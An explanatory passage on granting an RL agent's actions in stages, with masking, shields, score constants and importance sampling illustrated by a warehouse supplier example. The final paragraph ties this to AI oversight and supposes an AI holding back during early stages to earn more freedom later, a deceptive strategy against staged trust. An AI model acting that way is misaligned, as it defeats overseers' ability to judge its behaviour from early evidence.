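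Allowing the action in stages can supply some of the missing information. The warehouse might allow the new supplier on 10% of orders and only for small amounts. A program that would choose this supplier 1.8% of the time would then use it on about one order in 550. If the goods arrive, the company can relax the limits. Gradually removing a shield led to far fewer violations than switching it off at once, which suggests that this approach can work when agents keep learning.

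The company can also choose the new supplier's starting probability by adding a constant to its score. If an action is always masked, this doesn't affect the agent's behavior while the mask is on. With the established suppliers at 4, −1 and −3, a score of −0.6 would give the new one a probability of 1%. The same constant would give a different probability in another state, so the company would need to check the logs again. Changing the score of a sometimes-masked action is riskier, because it also affects the states where the agent already uses the action well.

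For a penalized action, the company might instead force the program to try the supplier on 1% of orders. This quickly shows people whether the supplier is reliable, but it speeds up training less than one might expect. If the program would choose the supplier only 0.01% of the time, correct importance sampling gives each forced order a weight of 0.01, so the average update is the same as before, though less noisy. Raising the score directly avoids this problem.

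Permitting actions in stages is useful only if early failures are visible, recoverable and similar to those that could come later. A dishonest supplier, for example, might deliver every small order and then keep the money from the first large one. The optimistic reply to Yudkowsky and Soares also relies on small steps, with each generation of AI helping to build and check a slightly more capable one. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a mock dictator to warn that the last step may differ from all the earlier ones. An AI that understands why its permissions are growing might hold back during the early stages to gain more freedom later, which an ordinary game policy can't do unless training has rewarded it for doing so.
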